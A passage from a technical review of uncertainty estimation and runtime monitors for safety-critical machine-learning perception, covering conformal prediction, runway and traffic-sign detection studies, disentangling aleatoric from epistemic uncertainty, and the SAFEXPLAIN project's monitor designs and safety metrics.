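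The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) examines how to form the groups and finds that sometimes this can only be done with knowledge of the subject. Each group also needs its own labelled data. The formula requires at least 99 calibration pictures per group for 99% coverage and at least 999 for 99.9%. Calibrating separately for snow doesn't guarantee coverage for signs with stickers on them unless someone also defines a group for those signs.

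Dario and colleagues list conformal prediction among the methods a landing system could use to discard uncertain outputs. The sign camera could likewise accept a prediction only when the set contains a single sign. But the guarantee applies to the average over all sets, so those with one sign can have lower coverage. Suppose 800 of 1,000 pictures get a single sign, which is wrong in 90 cases, and the other 200 get two signs, which are both wrong in 10 cases. Coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but about 11% of the accepted predictions are wrong.

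*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to give. For sets of answers, a combination of the two adapted best to individual cases and came closest to the desired coverage under different conditions. The wrapper's developers ran this comparison, but the result fits the reasoning above, because the wrapper supplies the groups that plain conformal prediction lacks.

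### Finding the whole runway

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to a three-step landing system. A detector draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's corners inside the box, and a third calculates the aircraft's position from them. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the second stage may lose a corner, and with fewer than three visible corners the calculated position becomes unreliable.

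They trained two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images and tested them on 2,315 images, some real and some synthetic. Their conformal score was how far each edge of the true box lay outside the predicted one. They set the permitted error at α = 0.3 and divided it equally among the box's four edges. Each edge can therefore fail in 7.5% of cases, and the enlarged box should contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time. One version enlarged every box by a fixed number of pixels on each side, and the other by a fixed proportion of its width and height.

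| Detector and margin | Whole runway inside | Average margin per side | Increase in box size | C-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 16% | 56.9% |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 13% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 13% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 11% | 52.7% |

The increase in size refers to the square root of the area. Coverage exceeded 70% in every case, probably because dividing the error by four is cautious, since several edges failing on the same image count as one failure. Zouzou and colleagues say the conformal experiments used 20% of the test set, or about 463 images. If they measured coverage on those images, sampling error alone is about 2 percentage points, so the order of the four versions means little.

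Zouzou and colleagues introduced C-mAP, which modifies the standard score for object detectors so that a box counts as correct only if it overlaps the runway well and contains all of it. Without the margins, the detectors scored 97% and 98% on the standard measure but only 0.8% and 1.3% on C-mAP, because at least one edge of the box nearly always cut into the runway. With the margins, C-mAP is still well below coverage because an incomplete box counts both as a false detection and as a missed runway. For example, 0.77 × 0.77 is 0.59, close to the 56.9% in the first row.

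The study shows that a small margin can make a detector much more useful to the next stage. The result still falls far short of what a landing requires, because about one runway in four was not fully covered. A smaller α would give larger boxes and need more calibration data. With four edges, the method needs at least 4/α − 1 images, which is 399 for 99% coverage and 3,999 for 99.9%, and the entire test set has fewer than 3,999 images.

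The margins also don't show which images are uncertain. The fixed margin for YOLOv5 adds 11.8 pixels to the left of every box, whether the runway is sharp or barely visible. An engineer could divide each calibration error by a predicted σ, so that the margin grows with the expected noise. Zouzou and colleagues similarly suggest applying conformal prediction to the outputs of ensembles or Bayesian models.

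### Noise or total error

None of these methods measures aleatoric uncertainty alone. A variance-predicting network comes closest to being designed for that, but it learns σ² from training examples. If none of them showed fog, its σ² for a foggy image is unreliable and may well be small. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that such estimates are only approximate and need to be tested for accuracy.

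Wrappers and conformal sets measure total error. A wrapper's bound for heavy rain may be high because rain hides the signs or because the training set had few rainy pictures, and the error count would be the same either way. In the runway results, the fixed margin averaged 8.8 pixels for YOLOv5 and 7.0 for YOLOv6 on the same images and at similar coverage. The aleatoric uncertainty in the images was the same for both, so at least part of YOLOv5's larger margin must come from the detector.

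### Abstaining, widening the margin or looking again

When a system abstains, it hands the case to a person or another system, which helps only if the recipient has more information. An expert who knows the patient may be able to classify an ambiguous blood sample. But a driver can't see behind a van any better than the car's camera can, and a second laboratory operator may only apply different class boundaries.

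The system can also act on the uncertainty without resolving it. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) simulated one vehicle following another at 60 to 80 km/h. The safe gap depends on how hard the leading vehicle can brake, which depends on the friction between its tyres and the road. Without an estimate, the follower has to assume the highest possible friction, 1.1. A learned model could estimate the friction, but too low an estimate would make the gap too short.

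They compared several ways to use such a friction estimate. A supervisor accepts the estimate if its uncertainty is below a limit and otherwise substitutes a friction value of 1.1. A margin selector uses the whole distribution to pick a value that the true friction is very unlikely to exceed.

| Method | Average gap, 0.1 s reaction time | Average gap, 0.8 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
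| One uncertainty estimate for all situations | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Supervisor | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Margin selector | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Margin selector with adjustable limit | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

The best method shortens both gaps by 4.3 metres, or 29% of the shorter gap and 13% of the longer one. The adjustable limit allows a one in 100,000 chance of error when a driver is supervising and one in a million otherwise.

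These limits are very strict. In a normal distribution, only one value in a million lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the estimated friction is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the safe value would be about 1.38, which is above the physical maximum, so the follower must assume the worst case again. Groß and colleagues find that an imprecise model doesn't help under strict limits. They also assumed that the system knows the distribution exactly. The lowest bound in the traffic-sign study, 0.72%, is 7,200 times one in a million. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that calibration data alone can't support limits this strict.

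*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) raises a different difficulty with substituting safe values in this way. Assuring quantities derived from perception may itself require assured perception. For instance, if a network detects the rain that determines a wrapper's bound, someone also has to assess that network's errors.

Taking another measurement can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. In the traffic-sign study, Groß and colleagues took a majority vote over successive pictures of each sign, which lowered the average error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%. By the tenth picture, the error rate had fallen to 3.7%, partly because the sign looks larger as the car approaches.

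A vote over successive pictures helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If three predictions each had an independent 8% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong for only about one sign in 2,000. But dirt on a sign or a steamed-up lens affects every picture in the series. When Groß and colleagues multiplied the uncertainties as though they were independent, the result was heavily overconfident. More pictures help most when something changes between them, such as the blur or the viewing angle. In the case of the pedestrian behind the van, slowing down shortens the car's stopping distance and gives it more time to get a view past the van.

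## Whether the three kinds can be told apart in operation

Suppose a car takes another picture when a sign is blurred but hands over to the driver when its networks never learned the sign. The car has to distinguish the two cases, so this design assumes that each monitor's score responds only to its own kind of uncertainty.

Nobody can observe the true amount of each kind of uncertainty, but developers can change the amount on purpose and see which scores change. More training data of the same sort should lower only the epistemic score. Random errors in the labels should raise only the aleatoric score. Pictures from unfamiliar conditions should raise the domain score, though it is less clear whether they should also raise the epistemic score.

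*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for telling aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty apart, consistency and orthogonality. A score is consistent if it rises and falls with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure, and orthogonal if it doesn't change with the other kind when the two vary independently. Consistency alone is a weak test, because a score for total uncertainty rises with either kind and would pass as a measure of both. The paper covers only these two kinds. Adding domain uncertainty would give three consistency conditions and six orthogonality conditions.

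### More data and noisier labels

Early evidence that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be told apart came mostly from plots of artificial data. For instance, *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) used points scattered around a cubic curve, with the most noise in the middle, and concluded from the plots that its method could separate the two.

For a more systematic test, de Jong and colleagues trained four types of model on pictures of clothing, measurements of wine, recordings of brain signals and CIFAR-10. In one experiment they varied the amount of training data from 1% to 100%. In another they used all the data but shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. They used the loss of accuracy in each experiment to measure the uncertainty they had added, and calculated how strongly each uncertainty score correlated with it.

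The summary figure is the average gap between four correlations and their ideal values, which are 1 between a score and its own kind of uncertainty and 0 between a score and the other kind. The table gives the averages over the four datasets for two ways of calculating the scores. The first is the usual split of the entropy into the members' average entropy and their mutual information. In the second, each network predicts a mean and a variance for its raw outputs before the softmax, and the average variance is the aleatoric estimate and the spread of the means is the epistemic one.

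| Method | Entropy split | Predicted variances |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect (switches off weights, not neurons) | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout (draws weights from learned bell curves) | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.434 | 0.590 |

A pair of scores that separates nothing gives a baseline. If both were the same total score, and it followed the loss of accuracy perfectly in both experiments, the four gaps would be 0, 0, 1 and 1, averaging 0.5. Every figure in the last column is worse than 0.5, and the entropy split is only moderately better. Consistency was mostly good with the entropy split, so most of its error comes from scores that follow the wrong kind of uncertainty.

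An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet did better, at 0.248. Its epistemic score barely correlated with label noise (0.015), but its aleatoric score correlated strongly with the amount of training data (0.947 in absolute value). An engineer could therefore attribute a change in the epistemic score to missing data, but a change in the aleatoric score could mean either missing data or noise.

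These correlations don't show how large the effects are. A score that rises linearly from 0.100 to 0.101 as accuracy falls has a perfect correlation, and so does one that rises linearly from 0.1 to 0.9. The leak behind the 0.947 could therefore be too small to affect a monitor with a fixed threshold.

Adding data can either raise or lower the aleatoric score. In an ensemble trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the score rose with more data, and its correlation with the error rate was −0.90. When de Jong and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, the score fell with more data, and the correlation was above 0.9. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues also varied the amount of data in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), and the aleatoric score fell in three of their four cases.

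The length of training may explain part of the difference. The networks trained from scratch on 1% of the data made 100 times as many passes through it, to prevent underfitting. Networks trained so many times on so few pictures can memorise them and become overconfident, which would make the aleatoric score too low. With too little training, the class probabilities stay flat and the score is too high. Either way, an engineer can't correct for the leak without knowing how it behaves in that particular network.

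Researchers disagree about how the epistemic score should respond to label noise. de Jong and colleagues expect it to stay level, but Wimmer and colleagues expect it to rise somewhat, because noise makes the boundaries between classes harder to learn. Simple statistics supports the second view. A probability estimated from 100 labels has a standard error of 0.01 when the true probability is 0.99 and 0.05 when it is 0.6. Noisier labels make the estimate less precise, so part of the measured rise in the epistemic score may be correct behaviour.

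### Two scores that rank pictures alike

A runtime monitor scores individual images, not whole datasets. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared the epistemic and aleatoric scores from the entropy split using rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that allow the split. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. For most methods, then, a monitor that rejected the images with the highest epistemic scores would reject nearly the same ones as a monitor that used the aleatoric scores.

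The softmax partly explains why average entropy and mutual information rise together. Suppose the raw scores of two networks favour "stop" over "no entry" by 5.5 and 4.5. Their probabilities for "stop" are 0.996 and 0.989, their average entropy is 0.06 bits and their mutual information is 0.001 bits. On another image, one network favours "stop" by 0.5 and the other favours "no entry" by 0.5. The networks again differ by 1, but the average entropy is now 0.96 bits and the mutual information 0.044 bits. Both measures rise near the boundary between two answers, even if the difference between the networks' raw scores stays the same.

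In reply to this result, de Jong and colleagues argue that correlated scores don't prove a failure, because the true uncertainties may be correlated too. If foggy pictures are rarer and more ambiguous than clear ones, both scores should be higher in fog.

Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They compared disagreement among human labellers with the models' epistemic scores from another formula, and estimated that at most 0.45 of the correlation on ImageNet was inevitable. The true limit could be higher, because errors in both measurements usually weaken a correlation, but the true link would have to be extremely strong to explain 0.99. Pretraining on ImageNet doesn't explain the result either. De Jong and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, and most of those networks' correlations were even higher.

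One pair of scores did separate, with a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance from the training pictures' features and the ordinary entropy of a single network. The Mahalanobis distance was also unrelated to the labellers' disagreement. This suggests that monitors for domain and aleatoric uncertainty can give largely independent signals if they use different calculations rather than two parts of the same one.

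### Shifted inputs

The Mahalanobis score was also the best at distinguishing ordinary ImageNet pictures from slightly corrupted ones, on which the classifier's accuracy was 27% lower. However, Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on corruptions of that strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of corruption. A density score based on a similar idea came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. A domain monitor may therefore need examples of the shift it is supposed to detect.

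Other scores also rise on unfamiliar inputs. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the increase in uncertainty was in the epistemic score, while an ensemble's epistemic and aleatoric scores both rose. They also tested rectangles that were nearly square, where the difficulty lies in the picture itself. The ensemble's aleatoric score rose as expected, but with the Laplace approximation most of the increase was again in the epistemic score. Changing the method would therefore change the diagnosis of the same picture.

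The aleatoric score can also fail to rise when it should. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trained networks on a wavy curve whose noise increased with the input. The training inputs ran from 0 to 10 and the test inputs from 10 to 15. The standard deviation of the true noise is about 50% larger at 15 than at 10, but ensembles and Flipout predicted a constant noise level beyond 10. (This is hardly surprising, since nothing in the training data guaranteed that the noise would go on increasing.)

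They also trained networks on photographs of faces, each labelled with an emotion by ten people, and examined the five most ambiguous test pictures. The aleatoric probabilities mostly resembled the labellers' votes, but the epistemic estimates differed widely between methods, and Flipout gave zero every time. Yet Flipout has the best average in de Jong and colleagues' table. The two studies set it up differently, in particular the starting distribution for the weights, so we can't tell from a method's name alone how well it separates the two kinds.

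### Objections to the entropy split

Better training might reduce some of these leaks, but the formula itself also relies on disputed assumptions: that mutual information is highest when the learner knows least, that the members' average entropy estimates the real ambiguity of a picture, and that these two amounts add up to the total uncertainty.

Suppose a model has learned nothing about a type of picture and gives equal weight to every probability of "stop" between 0 and 1. The total entropy is 1 bit, of which the formula assigns 0.28 to epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 to aleatoric. Another model has ruled out everything except two equally weighted possibilities, that such pictures always mean "stop" or that they never do. It has learned more, but its mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty, reaches the maximum of 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues use such cases to argue, as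 Hüllermeier also does, that the measure reflects conflict rather than ignorance.

They also object that the measure depends on where the plausible probabilities lie as well as how widely they spread. Their figures are 0.04 bits for probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 and 0.08 bits for probabilities between 0.45 and 0.85. The second figure appears to be an error, because direct calculation gives 0.039 bits for the first range and 0.043 bits for the second. The objection is correct in principle, but the effect in this example is small.

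The aleatoric half of the formula is no more reliable. If the pictures that the ignorant model has no information about all turn out to be stop signs, their true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. If half of them are stop signs, it is 1 bit. The estimate of 0.72 bits matches neither case and is correct only as an average over all possible proportions of stop signs.

Treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty causes a further problem. For the ignorant model, good measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two measures share a scale with the same maximum, aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, even if the pictures really are ambiguous. Wimmer and colleagues suggest treating the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty, or giving up either the sum or the shared scale.

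*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that two terms are too few for all the quantities they are used to describe. Researchers use "aleatoric" to mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, or the average entropy of the predictions of an ensemble's current members. These quantities are equal only in special cases. "Epistemic" has a similar range of meanings.

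Their alternative defines uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action in a given decision. The reducible part is the amount by which a specified plan for collecting data is expected to lower that loss. If a misreading is again ten times as bad as a handover, and a handover counts as a loss of 1, the car's uncertainty at an error chance of *p* is the smaller of 10*p* and 1, whatever the cause. At a 5% chance of error, it is 0.5.

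Even this measure depends on the model's own beliefs, which may be wrong, so they insist on checking it against outside data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) builds on their work and adds a separate bias term to bring this outside check into the measure. The term matters for errors that all members of an ensemble share, but the operator needs correct answers to estimate it.

### What defenders can still claim

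The strongest defence is that mutual information is useful in practice. When only two opposite models remain, a single label decides between them, so a picture with a high score is worth labelling. In active-learning experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, choosing examples by mutual information gave better predictions than choosing by total entropy, although total entropy was often the better estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. They suggest that mutual information tracks what the model will learn from the next label more closely than what it would learn from unlimited data. But on an artificial dataset from Hofman and colleagues, an ensemble learned faster when examples were chosen by total uncertainty.

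The separation may also fail because of the estimates rather than the concepts. Bickford Smith and colleagues interpret the entangled scores as inaccurate estimates from limited data. On this view, a better method could still separate the two kinds if its developers state exactly what they want to estimate. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't help an operator whose current scores are entangled.

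### When an unfamiliar input counts as both

The DEA factorisation assigns domain and epistemic uncertainty to different terms, but both can be high for the same picture. Both should be high for an unfamiliar picture when the training data leave several answers plausible. If every reasonable model gives the same answer, as for the stop sign in front of a circus tent, only the domain uncertainty is high.

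*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a simple case of the overlap, which can be restated with road signs. All the training pictures come from one country. In a neighbouring country, a certain sign always means "stop" or always means "no entry", and pictures from home contain no information about which. The mutual information is 1 bit, however many more pictures the developers collect at home. One labelled picture from the neighbouring country reduces it to zero.

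This contradicts the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more training data removes. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. A domain alarm may help identify the second part, because it indicates that the picture came from somewhere the training data didn't cover.

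The boundary between the two parts is gradual. Suppose one training picture in 10,000 comes from the neighbouring country. The expected uncertainty after *n* pictures is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ bits, which is 0.90 after 1,000 pictures and 0.37 after 10,000. More of the same data eventually removes the uncertainty, but one picture deliberately taken from the neighbouring country removes it immediately.

An ensemble can miss this kind of uncertainty completely. Young proves that under some forms of training all the members converge on the same prediction, so their disagreement falls to zero while the true uncertainty does not change. In the experiments, disagreement shrank by three orders of magnitude although the true value was constant. In a simplified model of networks that fit their data exactly, disagreement away from the data depends on the scale of the random starting weights, and doubling that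 scale quadruples the variance. Real ensembles probably fall between these two cases, so low disagreement on an unfamiliar picture is weak evidence that the uncertainty is low.

If only the ensemble raises an alarm, a plausible cause is a familiar-looking image of something with too few labelled examples, like the tram-crossing sign. If only the domain monitor raises one, the shift may be harmless, as when Badea and colleagues moved a network's features without changing its outputs, or the ensemble's networks may all be making the same wrong prediction.

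Comparing two monitors also requires that they use different calculations. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) includes an epistemic score that measures the distance from the input to the nearest class average, and a common domain monitor uses the same distance. If a car used it for both monitors, the two alarms would always go off together, and the second would add no information. Similarly, Mucsányi and colleagues count detecting corrupted images as an epistemic task, so their benchmark tests two kinds of uncertainty rather than three.

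### A question that the user can clarify

A language model can sometimes reduce its uncertainty by asking the user for missing information. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. The question is ordinary, so domain uncertainty is low, and a model may know every release date. The uncertainty is aleatoric if the model has only the user's words to go on, but becomes reducible, without retraining, if the model can ask "In which country?" The paper cites a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries were similarly ambiguous.

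The definitions stay consistent if the conversation is fixed at a particular moment, since a longer conversation is a different input. But this doesn't determine whether the system should ask for a missing fact, because the user may not know it either. Kirchhof and colleagues would rather study what is missing and who can supply it, though they accept that the old terms remain useful in training if researchers define them. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that methods built around single questions need a new framework for systems that interact over many steps.

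### Rejecting a prediction or choosing a response

Mixed scores do little harm in a system that uses them only to reject predictions. Each cause of error must raise at least one score, but it doesn't matter if several rise together. Mucsányi and colleagues measured the average accuracy after rejection on ImageNet, as Hofman and colleagues later did. Every method except the Mahalanobis distance scored above 0.91, and only a few beat an ordinary network. The Mahalanobis distance was the most clearly separated score in the benchmark, but it did worse here because it doesn't separate right from wrong predictions on familiar pictures.

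On ImageNet, the uncertainty scores ranked errors almost as well on heavily corrupted images as on clean ones, although the classifier's accuracy had fallen below 25%. On CIFAR-10, the ranking got worse as accuracy fell. An operator who relies on a single score for total uncertainty should therefore test it under the expected shifts.

Confusing the kinds of uncertainty matters more when a system responds differently to each. De Jong and colleagues give the example of a system that asks a person about an unfamiliar object (epistemic uncertainty) but takes a new picture of a hidden one (aleatoric uncertainty). If the aleatoric score rises in both cases, the system may keep photographing an unfamiliar object that it will never recognise.

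The loss from such mistakes depends on the alternatives. Suppose again that a misreading carries a loss of 10 and a handover a loss of 1, and that taking another picture carries a loss of 0.2. Half the doubtful signs are blurred, and another picture lowers the chance of misreading them from 30% to 2%. The networks never learned the other half, so another picture doesn't help, and the car hands over after taking it.

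| Policy | Blurred sign | Unlearned sign | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hand over | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take another picture first | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Choose by kind, without mistakes | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Choose by kind, wrong half the time | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

If the car always takes another picture first, it recovers two thirds of the possible saving without having to identify the kind of uncertainty. Choosing a response by kind is better only if the car identifies the kind correctly more than 75% of the time. These figures are invented, and the required accuracy would be different if there were no time for another picture. It is unknown whether current scores could reach the required accuracy, because the experiments that changed one kind of uncertainty at a time measured averages over whole datasets. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good separation on average doesn't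 guarantee good separation for an individual picture.

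## What several monitors achieve together

A system with a monitor for each kind of uncertainty also needs a rule for combining their alarms and a safe way to respond to them. Dario and colleagues tested one of several proposed designs on runway images. Its three monitors together caught about half of a detector's errors but also rejected many images the detector had handled correctly.

### From alarms to a decision

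*Safe AI* (2022) describes a design with two control channels. A learned component controls the system in normal operation, and a conventional controller can take over. A runtime monitor checks critical safety conditions and operates the switch between the two. If engineers build the monitor and the switch with traditional methods, safety no longer depends on the learned component.

To switch to a standby controller when needed, the monitor must be able to check the safety conditions without relying on the learned component. A car can do this for the gap to the vehicle ahead, because radar measures the distance independently. Radar can't read a speed-limit sign, so the sign camera's monitors have to evaluate the network's own prediction, and they will miss some errors. The standby controller doesn't help with missed errors, because they don't trigger the switch.

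The simplest way to combine several monitors is to reject a prediction if any of them raises an alarm. Another is to require at least two alarms. Suppose three independent monitors each catch half of the errors and reject 5% of the correct predictions. Rejecting on any alarm catches 87.5% of the errors and rejects 14% of the correct predictions. Requiring two alarms catches 50% of the errors, the same as a single monitor, but rejects only 0.7% of the correct predictions instead of 5%.

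The two-alarm rule, however, requires monitors that detect the same errors, and monitors for different kinds of uncertainty are meant to detect different errors. A sign with a hidden digit may trigger only the aleatoric monitor, so a system that required a second alarm would ignore the first. Developers who use a separate monitor for each kind of uncertainty therefore need the any-alarm rule and have to accept its false alarms.

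Under that rule, running the monitors one after another gives the same decision as running them all at once. The order affects how much computation is needed, because an early rejection makes the later checks unnecessary. It can also affect the fallback, if the system chooses one based on which monitor triggered the rejection.

Monitors can also cover different time scales. In a landing system, a present-time monitor might check the current image, while a near-past monitor checks whether the runway's position has jumped compared with the previous few images. A near-future monitor might predict whether the aircraft is about to leave the operational design domain (ODD). This prediction would give the fallback more time, but the alarm would depend on a forecast of the flight path.

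### The SAFEXPLAIN project

The DEA factorisation of Brando and colleagues came out of SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025. According to insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), the Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated its six partners. The aim was to make machine learning acceptable in safety-critical systems, with test cases from cars, railways and spacecraft.

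The project's report for its first 18 months is in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes three checks on a prediction, which match the three terms of the factorisation:

- The domain check asks whether the input differs from the training data, as when a dog appears in front of a system trained only to identify people.
- The epistemic check asks whether the model can make trustworthy predictions even on inputs similar to its training data.
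- The aleatoric check asks whether the input contains enough information, which it may not if objects overlap.

The report doesn't name a technique for any of them. The project also produced a procedure for developers, SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024). FSM stands for functional safety management, the steps a company takes to plan and check a product's safety. AI-FSM is an annex to a company's existing procedure and adds machine-learning steps to the V-model, a development sequence in which each design stage has a matching test stage. The published summary covers this life cycle but doesn't assign monitors to kinds of uncertainty.

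The later papers in CORDIS's publication list, *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*, relate more closely to particular monitors. They include a 2024 paper on ensembles and a 2025 paper on double and triple redundancy, in which a system runs two or three diverse versions of a function and compares their results. Disagreement between versions would suit the epistemic check, but that connection isn't in the list.

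In the space case, a network estimates the position and orientation of a satellite from camera images as another spacecraft approaches to dock with it. The company AIKO led this case and demonstrated it live with sensor noise, delayed frames and deliberate changes to the model. According to AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN*, the diagnostics detected every anomaly the engineers introduced. AIKO doesn't give the number of anomalies or false alarms. If there were ten anomalies, detecting all of them would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

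The choice of anomalies also limits what the demonstration can show about the three checks. Noisy images may be unfamiliar, but a delayed frame is a timing fault, and a deliberately altered model differs from one trained on too few examples. AIKO doesn't mention a test with ambiguous images.

The automotive case ran in CARLA, a driving simulator. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) describes one component that detects lanes and objects, another that applies braking rules, and a supervision component that checks for anomalies and poor perception. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes the plan for the railway case, which was to detect people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the doors. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025), which announces a June 2025 project webinar, refers to simplified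 versions of the three cases as "toy examples". The final demonstrations followed in September 2025.

These accounts show that the partners built and ran the architecture, but none gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for any of the three checks. One of the partners, exida Development, also published *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), a set of situations for each sector that could be a starting point for measuring these rates.

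### A framework with different boundaries

Dario and colleagues also propose three monitors, but they divide the work differently:

- An ODD monitor rejects inputs outside the specified operating conditions.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejects inputs that meet the specification but don't resemble the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor rejects inputs that this particular model seems to be getting wrong.

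The ODD and OOD monitors both address domain uncertainty. The ODD monitor compares the input with conditions that engineers wrote down, and the OOD monitor compares it with the data they collected. Neither needs the model, so both can run before it.

The OMS category includes almost everything else. It covers ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which developers use to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and softmax scores and conformal prediction, which respond to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together. It also covers consistency checks. For instance, a runway shouldn't vanish for a single frame of a video, and its outline shouldn't suddenly become taller than it is wide if the viewpoint has hardly changed.

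Combining epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in this way loses the information a system would need to choose between taking another picture and handing over. Since existing scores separate the two poorly, the loss may be small in practice. The OMS category also has a clear test, because developers can compare the monitor's alarms with the model's actual errors without deciding what caused each error.

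### The runway experiment

The images are all synthetic and come from LARD, the public dataset whose training images often failed the landing specification. Dario and colleagues removed the images outside the ODD, then used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. They divided the data by runway so that near-identical views of one runway could not appear in both sets. The test set has 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

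The detector is a small version of YOLOv5, pretrained on other images and then trained for 20 epochs on the runway images. It draws a box around the runway. Dario and colleagues count the box as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is at least 0.7. Many applications require 0.5.

Requiring an overlap of 0.7 is strict. If the predicted box is the right size but shifted sideways by a fraction *s* of its width, the overlap is (1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*), which falls below 0.7 once *s* exceeds about 0.18. A requirement of 0.5 would allow a shift of a third of the width. Some of the errors in the experiment are therefore boxes in roughly the right place.

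The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, meaning that it missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it. According to the paper, the detector found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, at least 21.9% of the images would be wrong, so the two figures may come from different detector settings.

The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the limits for a landing. In the experiment, it reads the position and angles from the records that accompany each image. The OOD monitor checks the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edge detail. The OMS monitor, a box monitor, raises an alarm if the network's features for a detected runway fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

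### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The experiment's three metrics come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. They give each situation two values: a safety return, *S*, which measures how safe the events following a prediction are, and a mission return, *M*, which measures how much of its task the system completes. Averaged over all the situations that the system may encounter,

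safety gain = *S*(with monitor) − *S*(without monitor),

residual hazard = *S*(perfect model) − *S*(with monitor),

availability cost = *M*(without monitor) − *M*(with monitor).

Adding the safety gain to the residual hazard cancels *S*(with monitor) and leaves the hazard of the system without a monitor.

Nobody can calculate these returns exactly for a real aircraft, because they depend on everything that happens afterwards. Dario and colleagues therefore simplify by assuming that every image the detector gets wrong is equally dangerous and every rejection is safe. The safety gain is then the share of all images that the detector got wrong and the monitor rejected. The residual hazard is the share that were wrong but accepted, and the availability cost is the share that were correct but rejected. If a detector is wrong on 20 images out of 100, and a monitor rejects 5 of those 20 and 10 of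 the other 80, the safety gain is 0.05, the residual hazard is 0.15 and the availability cost is 0.10.

Guerin and colleagues warn that such figures apply only to the model and domain tested. The same box monitor might do better or worse with another runway detector.

### Half the hazard, 41% of the images

In the following table, the first three columns of figures are the published results. The last two are arithmetic from those results.

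| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Accepted images that were wrong | Rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% | 21% |
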